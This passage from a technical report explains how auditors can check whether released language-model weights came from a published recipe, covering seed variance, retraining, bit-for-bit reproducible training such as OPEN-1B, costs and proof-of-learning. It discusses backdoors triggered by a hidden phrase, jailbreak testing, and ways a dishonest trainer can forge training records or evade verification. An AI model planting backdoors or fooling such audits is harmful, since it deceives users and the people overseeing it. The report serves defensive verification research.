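In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed weights at different times during training, mostly in small image classifiers. To see whether two finished networks had found the same solution, they mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions and measured how much worse the mixtures performed. Changing a single weight at the start of training made the mixtures much worse, but equally small changes 0.5% of the way through had a much weaker effect. The gap between the networks also did not keep growing exponentially, so the one-weight calculation describes only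 part of a run.

This suggests that an auditor who restarts from a later checkpoint will usually get a closer copy than one who starts from the beginning. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned an early OLMo model on mathematics problems, longer pretraining sometimes made the fine-tuning less stable.

### Whether the copies behave alike

Different weights would matter less to an auditor if the models still behaved the same way. Chang and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

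Chang and colleagues started with 75 base models from Ai2, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Ai2 had trained three models with different pretraining seeds on each of 25 data recipes, or selections of training text. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety training twice, with two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples, producing 150 models.

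Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another model, WildGuard, classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. This gave every model a non-refusal rate for every prompt. To compare two models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation r between the models' rates across the prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rates rose and fell together perfectly, while 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

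Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers corrected for this by calculating

r / √(ρₐρ_b),

where ρₐ and ρ_b measure how reliable each model's rates are. They estimated reliability by comparing the rates from a model's odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers. In one set of models with the same base model, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.932 to 0.985.

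Chang and colleagues also repeated one of the main recipe's pretraining runs twice in full, using the original seed, so the results include an extra row for that recipe.

| What the two models have in common | Main recipe | Average over 25 recipes |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| The same data and pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 | Not tested |
| The same data, but different pretraining seeds | 0.814 | 0.811 |
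| Different data and different pretraining seeds | Not reported separately | 0.779 |

The 0.844 is the most important result for an auditor. Both reruns started from the same weights as the original and read the data in the same order, but they ended up not much more like the original than a model with a different seed. The distance between the original's weights and the first rerun's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two models with different seeds. Yet the reruns scored almost the same as Ai2's three models on ten benchmarks, averaging 58.1% and 57.8% against 57.9%.

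Chang and colleagues could not match Ai2's type of GPU or its exact software versions, but this probably had little effect, because the two reruns shared the same hardware and software and still had a correlation of only 0.851 with each other. The researchers also trained one model that shared only the original's starting weights and another that shared only its data order. Sharing either one seemed to make no difference.

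A jailbreak that works on one model may not work on a retrained copy. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates and found the most successful one for each model. Two models from the same pretraining run had the same best template 67% of the time. For models trained on the same data with different pretraining seeds, the figure fell to 27%.

There are some reasons for caution:

- The largest models had 1 billion parameters, and all the same-seed reruns copied one original. Another original might give a figure noticeably different from 0.844.
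- The small advantage of sharing a seed did not hold for every kind of prompt. On harmless prompts, same-seed runs were slightly *less* alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851).
- WildGuard missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but a check against human labels reduced this to 28%. When two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models themselves, models from the same pretraining run were still more alike than models from different runs.

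The correlations also make separate runs look more alike than they are, because almost every model refuses the bluntest requests and complies with the strongest jailbreaks. For prompts that combined a standard template with a standard request, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each request. This widened the gap between same-run and different-run correlations from 0.210 to 0.525.

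### What stays the same across runs

Overall ability is much more stable. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. Some of their results were:

| Test | Number of questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation across the ten models (percentage points) |
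|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.8 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.0 |

Scores varied most on the tests with very few questions. On a large test like HellaSwag, a model retrained from the same recipe should score within a fraction of a point of the original.

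Equal scores can conceal many different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Together with the originals, this gave ten runs of each size. They measured agreement on individual multiple-choice answers with Cohen's κ, which is

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Accuracy was nearly the same from seed to seed, but κ was only about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for random guesses among four options, this means that the models gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

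In two of the ten runs at the largest size, the training loss suddenly jumped and the models' scores fell well below those of the other eight. Neither model had anything planted in it. An auditor who retrained a model only once and got a run like this could easily conclude that the developer had left something out of the recipe.

### What a comparison with retrained models can show

The released model is one of many that the same recipe could have produced. Even an honest retraining run will produce a model with different weights and many different answers. A difference between the retrained model and the release is therefore evidence of tampering only if it is larger than the differences between honest runs.

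*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares retraining from the same recipe to measuring an object twice to learn how precise a ruler is. In its fine-tuning experiments, the variation between repeated runs was about twice as large as the error bars researchers usually quote. An auditor needs several retrained models to measure this variation.

Retraining is most useful when the auditor already has a specific behavior to test. Suppose a former colleague of the Northgate employee reveals the phrase "before the long weekend". The auditor trains k new models from the published recipe, then asks them and the released model the same shopping questions, with and without the phrase. If only the released model favors Northgate, its training probably included something that the published recipe leaves out.

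To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that the recipe is complete and that each model trained on it has a probability q of picking up the behavior. The chance that the release has it and none of the k new models do is

q(1 − q)ᵏ.

Whatever q is, this probability is at most 25% for one new model, about 8% for four, and 5% for seven. In the Northgate case it is probably far lower, because an innocent cause in the published data, such as news of a holiday sale, would probably have affected most of the new models too.

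This calculation assumes that the auditor chose the behavior before looking at the release. If the auditor instead searches the release for oddities and picks the strangest one, its absence from the other models shows little, since every model has some quirks of its own. A fairer method is to search all k + 1 models equally hard without knowing which is the release. If the recipe is complete, the strangest finding is equally likely to come from any of them, so it will come from the release with probability 1/(k + 1). Getting this down to 5% takes 19 new models, which few auditors could afford. Biderman and colleagues decided against repeating the Pythia runs because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million.

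Even a convincing result shows only that there was an undeclared input, which may have an innocent explanation. The developer might have published a slightly different version of the data, or forgotten to mention a bug it later fixed. If the new models do favor Northgate, the published data or code is the likely cause, and the auditor should search there. If only some do, chance plays a part, and the auditor will need more runs to find out how large a part.

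An auditor who is mainly worried about post-training can make a sharper comparison by starting from the developer's published base model and repeating only the later stages. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between models was 0.985 when only the later stages were repeated, compared with 0.814 to 0.844 when pretraining was repeated too. Because untampered copies would vary much less, a smaller discrepancy would stand out. This method would work well for catching the Northgate employee, but it would not detect anything that someone planted during pretraining, because the new models would inherit it from the base model.

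### Why this does not help to find an unknown trigger

If nobody tells the auditor about the long weekend, the retrained models are of little use, because ordinary prompts almost certainly won't contain the trigger phrase. On those prompts, the released model will differ from the retrained models in thousands of small ways, just as the retrained models differ from one another, and none of these differences would lead the auditor to the phrase.

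Comparing the weights doesn't work either. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the weights of the original and its first same-seed rerun had a cosine similarity of only 0.11, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction and 0 that they were unrelated. If the auditor subtracted one set of weights from the other, nearly all of the difference would be the amplified effect of rounding, which would probably hide a backdoor's contribution.

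Retrained models could still help an auditor who uses another method to look for triggers. For example, the auditor could run Microsoft's scanner on the release and on the retrained models. A candidate phrase that changes the behavior of all of them is less suspicious than one that affects only the release, but the auditor can make this comparison only for phrases the scanner finds.

### Using the retrained model instead

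Someone who only wants a model they can trust may not need to check whether the released weights came from the published recipe. They can instead train their own model from that recipe, using inputs they control. The new model won't contain a backdoor that came from anything outside the recipe. If they also choose a new seed, the developer can't have planted anything through its choice of random numbers.

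The retrained model should be about as capable as the released one. Amirkhanyan and colleagues' copy of Olmo 3 7B was about as capable as the original after the training stages they repeated.

Retraining does not remove the need for a content check, because the new model will learn from any poisoned documents in the published data. A planted behavior should survive a change of seed much better than a model's accidental weaknesses do, because the model learns it directly from the data. Souly and colleagues' backdoors, for example, worked with three different seeds. Malicious training code would also affect the retrained model.

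The retrained model needs its own safety testing too. Thousands of people may have used the original release and reported its failures, but Chang and colleagues' results suggest that many of those reports won't apply to the copy and that it will have weaknesses nobody has found yet. Retraining also protects only the people who do it. If a company retrains a model and shares the weights, everyone who downloads them has to trust that company, just as the company would have had to trust the original developer.

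## Training that can be repeated bit for bit

Retraining is an imprecise check for tampering because the new weights differ from the original ones whether or not anyone has tampered with the process. If the arithmetic gave identical results every time, faithfully repeating the training would produce exactly the released weights, and a difference of even one bit would need an explanation. A few teams can now train models with this level of reproducibility.

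### Deterministic and bitwise-reproducible training

Deterministic training gives the same bits each time on the same hardware and software. Bitwise-reproducible training also gives the same bits on different hardware.

Determinism is much easier to achieve. Yang and colleagues explain that PyTorch has a deterministic mode, which replaces operations that can vary with ones that can't, and stops with an error if it has no replacement. It guarantees the same result only within one release of PyTorch on one platform. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's Megatron Core as a training system that can make repeated runs match, which takes about 2% longer.

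A deterministic run is useful to the engineers who own the cluster but harder for an auditor to repeat, because the auditor would need the same type of GPU and probably the same number of them. The number of GPUs affects how the software splits up its sums. Rhyner and colleagues trained a model on two GPUs and got the same bits when they repeated the run. When they used four GPUs and changed nothing else, the results were different.

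### Recording how the trainer rounded

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get the same results from different types of GPU. The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits. The 64-bit results from two GPUs usually differ only in the last few digits, which the rounding removes.

This fails when a result falls near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. Suppose both computers round to three digits, and the trainer's GPU gets 1.23499 while the auditor's gets 1.23501. The trainer rounds to 1.23 and the auditor to 1.24, so a difference of 0.00002 grows to 0.01. To prevent this, the trainer keeps a log of which way it rounded. The auditor sees "down" in the log and also rounds to 1.23.

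The auditor shouldn't always copy the trainer's rounding direction, though. If the trainer gets 1.23001 and the auditor gets 1.22999, both results round to 1.23 without the log, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1.22. The trainer therefore writes "ignore" in the log whenever a result is already very close to a three-digit number.

Srivastava and colleagues used this method to train an image classifier with 23 million parameters and to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The weights matched exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor had to correct only about 20 roundings in each step of the GPT-2 run.

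The log's size is the main drawback, because the trainer can't tell in advance which entries the auditor will need. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 18 megabytes per step of only 512 tokens. At that rate, training on 400 billion tokens would produce about 14 petabytes, and a larger model would produce more. Srivastava and colleagues also left distributed training, in which many GPUs share the work, for later.

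A dishonest trainer could also use the log to cheat. If the auditor copies the trainer's choice in n places, the trainer can pick from up to 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough freedom to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice, since all of those models come from the declared data, but they say the question needs more study. It should be taken seriously because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor through the random numbers alone.

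### Fixing the order of every sum

The other route is to make every computer do the same additions in the same order, so there are no differences to correct. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, a library from Gensyn that does this. Gensyn later trained OPEN-1B.

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which produces a grid of numbers, each the sum of a long list of products. The numbers in the grid don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once in any order. RepOps allows this, but it adds the products within each sum one at a time in a fixed order, so no log is needed.

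The 2025 version used 32-bit arithmetic and ran on a single GPU. On an A100 GPU, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer than with PyTorch, and on an older T4 it took 374% longer. Arun and colleagues also criticized the rounding-log method because nothing guarantees that differences between GPUs will stay within the extra digits.

A fixed order works only if every chip also rounds each operation in the same way. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a problem for tensor cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that multiply matrices fastest. Nvidia doesn't document how they round floating-point sums, and the details change from one generation to the next. Cooper and colleagues avoided tensor cores and got identical results from three generations of GPU in all seven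 of their tests. With Nvidia's standard library, none of the seven gave the same bits on all three. The tests ran finished models, which is simpler than training.

Avoiding tensor cores, the fastest part of the chip, makes training very slow. OPEN-1B avoids this slowdown by using them for 8-bit integers. Integer sums need no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. A product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so the GPU can add about 130,000 products in a 32-bit total before it could overflow.

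### Deterministic training at DeepSeek

The largest model with published details of deterministic training is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek (2026) rewrote the main kernels so that a token gets the same result wherever it falls in a batch, and so that repeated training runs match bit for bit.

The gradient calculation for attention is a common source of variation between runs, so DeepSeek gave each GPU core its own running total and added the totals in a fixed order. It also replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own. DeepSeek says the effect on performance is minimal and that determinism helps its engineers find the cause of hardware faults and sudden jumps in the loss.

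This shows that determinism is practical at very large scale, but outsiders can't use it to check the model. DeepSeek published the weights, but its model card describes the pretraining data mainly as two broad categories, public and licensed. DeepSeek also doesn't claim that other types of hardware would give the same bits. A government inspector with access to DeepSeek's computers could perhaps choose a training step and watch the company repeat it. The inspector would also need the random numbers DeepSeek used, because it rounds some gradients up or down at random to reduce communication.

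### How Gensyn trained OPEN-1B

OPEN-1B is the main example of a language model whose developer intended outsiders to replay its training. It has 1.61 billion parameters. Donaghy and colleagues pretrained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 GPUs for 27.8 days. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint from every 100 steps and a hash for every step. (A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same one.)

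Donaghy and colleagues wanted Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs to produce bit-for-bit identical results. Fixing the order of addition was not enough, because several other differences between these chips also change the results.

One way chips differ is in how they round a × b + c, a calculation that a model performs constantly. Some round once, at the end, and others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 + 0.006. The exact answer is 5.6148, so rounding once gives 5.61. Rounding the product first gives 5.61 + 0.006 = 5.616, which rounds to 5.62. RepOps always rounds twice. Cooper and colleagues chose to round once, which works just as well as long as every device does it.

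Chips also handle very small numbers differently. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers closer to zero than about 10⁻³⁸ need a special format with fewer digits. Nvidia GPUs and ordinary processors keep these numbers by default, while Apple GPUs replace them with zero. Since RepOps can't make Apple GPUs keep them, it makes all other chips replace them with zero too.

Even division can give different results on different hardware. An ordinary processor divides a number by 6 directly, while Nvidia's software multiplies it by a rounded value of 1/6, which can change the last digit. RepOps avoids this mismatch by using multiplication on all hardware.

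Random numbers are a bigger problem, because the same seed gives different sequences on different types of chip. Most generators produce each number from the one before, and a GPU running thousands of generators in parallel may assign the numbers differently when the size of the job changes. RepOps instead computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i. The millionth starting weight is therefore the same on any chip, regardless of what the chip computed earlier. OPEN-1B used the seed 42, and the order of the data was the only source of randomness during its training.

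### A data order that doesn't depend on the cluster

Ordinary training software often gives each GPU its own share of the files and its own random generator, so using a different number of GPUs changes the order of the text. Donaghy and colleagues defined a single sequence of text for the whole run. One random generator chooses which source, such as web pages or code, supplies the next document. Others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The program joins the chosen documents, cuts the text into windows of 4,097 tokens, and numbers the windows from zero.

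The program divides the windows among the GPUs only after this. With R GPUs, GPU number r gets every window whose number leaves remainder r when divided by R. Adding GPUs changes which GPU reads a window, but not the window's contents or the training step that uses it. A single computer can therefore read all the windows for a step.

The GPUs must also combine their gradients in a fixed order. Gensyn's cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each. Within a machine, the software added the eight GPUs' gradients in order of their number. It then combined the totals from the six machines, g₁ to g₆, in pairs:

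((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆).

Nvidia's standard communication software combines gradients in an order that suits the cluster and that a single computer can't reproduce. The fixed order is slower, taking 2.8 seconds instead of 0.8 to combine one test block of gradients on six machines.

### Replaying one step

An auditor with one computer can replay a step by doing the work of all 48 GPUs in turn. In the main part of the run, a step covers 1,152 windows, or about 4.7 million tokens.

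1. Load the weights and optimizer state from just before the step, and find the right place in the data.
2. Act as the first GPU. Compute the gradients for its 24 windows, in six groups of four, and add them up.
3. Do the same for the other 47 GPUs, adding each result to the total in the order the cluster used.
4. Use the optimizer to update the weights.
5. Hash the result and compare it with the hash that Gensyn published for that step.

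One H100 would need about 15 minutes for steps 2 to 4 at the speed Gensyn measured, and a laptop would need much longer. The weights, the optimizer's averages and one full set of gradients take up about 23 gigabytes, so memory is manageable at this size. In the same formats, a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 22 terabytes.

The auditor can begin only from a published checkpoint. To check step 50,050, for example, they would have to start from the checkpoint at step 50,000 and rerun the next 50 steps.

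The replay must also copy any exceptions to the normal procedure. Gensyn's program skipped five updates whenever the gradients became unusually large, which happened twice. If an auditor's program applies the same rule to identical gradients, it will skip the same updates.

### What a matching hash proves

If the hashes match, running the declared code on the declared data turns the published state before that step into the published state after it, so nobody added an undeclared document to that step or edited the weights during it. This is much stronger evidence than a similar loss curve, because even one extra document would almost certainly change the hash.

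A match at one step does not verify the other 80,956. To connect the recipe to the released weights, auditors have to trust RepOps and collectively show that the run began with the weights that seed 42 produces, that each step began where the last one ended, and that the final state is the file people download.

A match is only a correspondence check, so it doesn't rule out poisoned documents in the public datasets that Gensyn used. Donaghy and colleagues correctly say that their approach makes it possible to detect backdoors planted with *undisclosed* data, but finding one planted with disclosed data still requires a content check.

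A mismatch is more informative here than in ordinary training because rounding can't explain it. The developer may have cheated, or the auditor may have made a mistake or used a faulty computer. Arun and colleagues designed a procedure to settle such disputes. The two sides exchange hashes to find the first training step on which they disagree, then the first operation within that step. A referee checks that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee will reach the right answer as long as at least one side is honest.

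### Who has checked OPEN-1B

The evidence that OPEN-1B works as described still comes from its developer. Engineering problems stopped the run several times, and the cluster had to repeat some steps after restarting. Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes of the repeated steps to check the restarts. This was a useful test, but it ran on the same cluster as the original training. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the OPEN-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of devices. No outside group seems to have published a replay since.

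Gensyn has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Verde* page describes a planned worldwide market where anyone can rent out computing hardware, and says this requires a way to check the work of untrusted suppliers. *Introducing REE* presents a Gensyn product that lets customers rerun a model and check its output. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps "proprietary", although they list it among the things they are providing. An independent replay, ideally with a separately written library, would be far more convincing than further tests by Gensyn.

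The public record also covers only pretraining. OPEN-1B is a base model that has had no post-training, the stage where the Northgate employee would have worked.

### How much slower the training was

Donaghy and colleagues measured the slowdown by training the same model with ordinary PyTorch in 16-bit arithmetic. The table shows how many tokens per second each version processed. The ratios compare PyTorch's speed with that of each RepOps version.

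| Machines (eight H100s each) | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | Ratio for 8-bit | Ratio for 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 23,600 | 6.8 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 46,800 | 6.5 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 91,800 | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 129,100 | 5.2 | 8.8 |

The gap narrowed with more machines partly because the network between them was slow. These delays affected PyTorch more because it spent less time on arithmetic. On a faster network, the slowdown at six machines would probably be closer to that on one machine.

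These measurements also exclude the time spent computing hashes. The real run computed a hash at every step, which took about six seconds and reduced the speed on six machines to 169,400 tokens per second. PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast. Gensyn hopes to remove most of the delay by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

There was a cost in quality too. After 400 billion tokens, the training loss of the 8-bit model was about 0.2 higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version. Donaghy and colleagues fitted a formula to OPEN-1B's loss on text outside the training set, where T is the number of training tokens in billions:

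L ≈ 3.44 T^(−0.050).

If the formula holds beyond the tested range, reducing the loss by 0.2 would take about five times as much text. The 16-bit version of RepOps would have trained on about 60% as much text in the same time, which by the same formula raises the loss by only about 0.06. It might therefore have produced a better model for the same money.

The slowdown also limited how much text Gensyn could afford to use. The OLMo 2 model with about 1 billion parameters learned from 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many, and it does better on most tests:

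| Test | OPEN-1B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the main set of tests | 25.4 | 31.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 54.1 | 67.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 30.0 | 50.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.9 | 26.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.2 | 26.1 |

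Both models score close to chance on MMLU, where each question has four options. OPEN-1B's lead on ARC-Challenge is odd given its other results. OLMo's score there is also close to chance, so how the test presented the questions may partly explain the lead.

OPEN-1B is therefore more useful as a demonstration than as a model. Unlike OLMo, it was trained in 8-bit, and it also had much less training text and a different design, so comparing their scores doesn't show that reproducible arithmetic makes models worse in general.

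### Whether exact training has to be slow

Rhyner and colleagues published a much faster method, CertiSum, in November 2026. Like Gensyn, they use numbers with few digits so that sums need no rounding. Their numbers have only 4 bits each and are grouped in blocks of 32 that share a scale. Modern GPUs can multiply numbers in this format very quickly.

After a change of units, such a sum becomes a sum of whole-number products, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … . The GPU adds them in a format that can hold 24 binary digits exactly. If

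|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … < 2²⁴,

then no running total can ever need rounding, whatever the order. (The method also checks that the numbers are not too large or small for the format.) On educational web text, this was true of 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplications.

CertiSum checks the condition using a quick upper limit, the largest |b| times the sum of the |a| values, because checking it directly would take as long as the multiplication itself. If the limit is below 2²⁴, the GPU's normal answer must be exact. If not, the program tries tighter limits and, if those fail too, recomputes the answer exactly. For attention and nearly all the weight gradients, it uses exact arithmetic from the start.

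Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs. The final weights and optimizer state matched to the last bit, on one GPU and on four. In a separate test on AMD hardware, they changed the number of GPUs several times during the run, and the result still matched. With larger batches, each step of the exact method was 12% to 61% slower than in ordinary 4-bit training, but no slower than in ordinary 16-bit training.

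This suggests that bitwise-reproducible training probably doesn't always have to be five to seven times slower. But the test covered only 200 steps on at most four GPUs, which is small compared with OPEN-1B's run. CertiSum also needs recent GPUs that can multiply 4-bit numbers, so an auditor with an old laptop would find it harder to replay the training.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat exactly because the model generates some of its own training data. One program runs the model to produce attempts at a task, and another uses those attempts to update the weights. The two programs usually do their arithmetic differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each token the model generated.

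Researchers have begun to remove this disagreement, mainly because it makes training less stable. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make the two programs agree to the last bit. *Detent* (2026) reports achieving this while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. Over 100 steps, the two programs agreed on every token, and each step took at most 4% longer than usual.

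To recreate the model's attempts, an outside auditor would also need the tasks, the random numbers used to choose each token, the scoring rule and any software the model used. If the model searched the web, the auditor would need the pages as they were that day.

If the developer published the attempts and their scores, an auditor could replay the weight updates without running the model on the tasks again. The replay would expose an edit to the weights, but the auditor would still have to check that the model wrote those attempts and that the declared rule produced those scores. Otherwise, the Northgate employee could write a few attempts by hand and give them high scores, and the replay would still reproduce the resulting weights.

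## The cost of repeating a run, and checking only part of it

The computing needed to repeat a training run, exactly or approximately, might cost less than a laptop for a small model, but for the largest models it is far beyond any ordinary audit budget. Several methods try to avoid most of this cost by checking only part of the run.

### What a full repeat costs

The basic cost of a run is the number of GPUs times the hours times the hourly price per GPU. Rental prices vary a lot, so suppose an hour costs $2 on an A100 or H100 and $5 on the newer B300.

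Ai2 pretrained its smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million parameters, in about a day on one machine with eight B300s:

8 × 24 = 192 GPU-hours, or $960.

The two later stages add 200 billion tokens to the original 423 billion, so repeating those as well would cost about half as much again. The 2.7-billion-parameter model took about a week on 16 such machines:

16 × 8 × 7 × 24 = 21,504 GPU-hours, or about $108,000.

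If the developer doesn't publish the training time, an auditor can estimate it by assuming six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained on 210 billion tokens each needed about 8.8 × 10²¹ operations. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At half that rate, one run takes about 15,700 GPU-hours and costs about $31,000. Olmo 3 7B is the same size but was trained on about 28 times as much text, so the same calculation gives about $880,000, though it would cost less on newer GPUs.

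For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, explains that Ai2 used 1,024 H100s for pretraining and fewer for the next two stages. At about 56 days on the full cluster, the cost is

1,024 × 56 × 24 ≈ 1.38 million GPU-hours, or about $2.75 million.

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish their costs, so any figure for a frontier run is a guess. If such a run takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as Olmo 3 32B, at the same price per operation, it would cost between $275 million and $2.75 billion.

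| Run | GPU-hours | Approximate cost | Who could pay to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 275M, pretraining only | 192 | $960 | A student with a small grant |
| A 7B model on 210 billion tokens | 15,700 | $31,000 | A university group |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 21,500 | $108,000 | A research group with a grant for this purpose |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.38 million | $2.75 million | A company, a government or a large nonprofit |
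| A frontier run (a guess) | 138 million to 1.4 billion | $275 million to $2.75 billion | A few governments and the largest companies |

Outsiders have already repeated training runs that need little compute. By the same kind of estimate, each same-seed rerun by Chang and colleagues needed only about 400 GPU-hours on H200s.

Repeating only the post-training is much cheaper. Wolfe says that pretraining, including the experiments for it, took over 90% of the computation for Olmo 3. Post-training can still be expensive, though. The 21 extra days of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 used 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 an hour. Repeating the supervised fine-tuning, where the Northgate employee's conversations might be, should cost far less.

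Exact reproducibility makes a run more expensive for now. Training OPEN-1B took 27.8 days on 48 H100s, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, and cost about $64,000. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary PyTorch on one machine, the same training would take about 3,100 GPU-hours and cost about $6,000.

### Storage, failures and staff

Anyone who wants to check a run in pieces needs its checkpoints. For each parameter, an OPEN-1B checkpoint holds a 2-byte weight and two 4-byte optimizer averages. Each checkpoint therefore takes 16 gigabytes, and the roughly 810 that Gensyn saved take 13 terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them costs $260 a month. Saving a checkpoint at every step would take 1.3 petabytes and cost $26,000 a month.

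Each checkpoint of Olmo 3 32B would take up 320 gigabytes in the same format. Pretraining had about 700,000 steps, so saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would fill about 2.2 petabytes, which would cost $45,000 a month to store. A developer might pay that during an audit but probably wouldn't pay it indefinitely.

Failures add a little to the compute a run needs. Engineering problems stretched OPEN-1B's run to 29.5 days, so 48 GPUs spent about 1.7 days (about 2,000 GPU-hours, or 6% of the total) without doing useful training. An auditor doesn't have to repeat the developer's failed experiments, but will probably have some new failures, like the data-loading bug in Amirkhanyan and colleagues' copy of Olmo 3 7B.

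Finding such bugs takes skilled people. Two engineers at $20,000 a month each, working on a repeat for three months, add $120,000, which is more than the hardware cost in any of the first three rows of the table. So for small models, a developer can cut the cost of an audit most by publishing code that works the first time.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way to settle who had trained a model. They assumed that a thief would not spend as much computation as the real owner. It works like this:

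1. The trainer saves checkpoints W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on during training, and records the data and settings for the segment between each pair.
2. The trainer gives all of this to a verifier.
3. The verifier chooses a few segments, usually the ones in which the weights moved furthest.
4. For each chosen segment i, the verifier loads Wᵢ₋₁, repeats the training, and gets new weights Ŵᵢ.
5. The verifier accepts the segment if Ŵᵢ is close enough to Wᵢ.

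Choi and colleagues measure closeness with the error

e = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a difference between two sets of weights. An e of 0.05 means that the verifier's weights missed the trainer's by 5% of the distance that training moved them. The verifier accepts the segment if e is below some tolerance ε.

The tolerance is a serious weakness. It has to be larger than the differences between honest runs, or the verifier will accuse honest trainers. A dishonest trainer can then push the weights by nearly that much in any direction. Each check starts from the trainer's own checkpoint, so these small pushes never add up in the verifier's measurements, but they can add up in the model. Over 100 segments, honest rounding errors in random directions would partly cancel and grow to about 10 times the size of one error, while 100 deliberate pushes in the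 same direction would add up to 100 times. (This ignores the way training itself amplifies some changes and shrinks others.)

Researchers have also found ways to forge a whole record. A forger can pick supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished model. They can also add carefully chosen noise to the training documents, or reorder them, so that each step moves the weights towards the finished model. If they know that the verifier looks at the largest weight changes, they can keep the dishonest ones small. Arun and colleagues conclude that verification methods like this are perhaps suitable only for low-value tasks.

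### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues added two defenses to this scheme. The first takes away most of the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the data order. Before training, the trainer hashes every document and computes a seed

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order. Changing one letter in one document gives a completely different start and order, so a trainer who has used one dataset can't later find another that fits the same checkpoints.

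The number r lets an honest trainer run several experiments on the same data. But it also lets a trainer choose among 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible seeds, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed why it is risky to let a trainer choose random numbers. A verifier could remove that choice by supplying r after the trainer has committed to the data.

The second defense relies on the fact that a language model briefly fits text it has just read better than other text. For a document d and weights W, let

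M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

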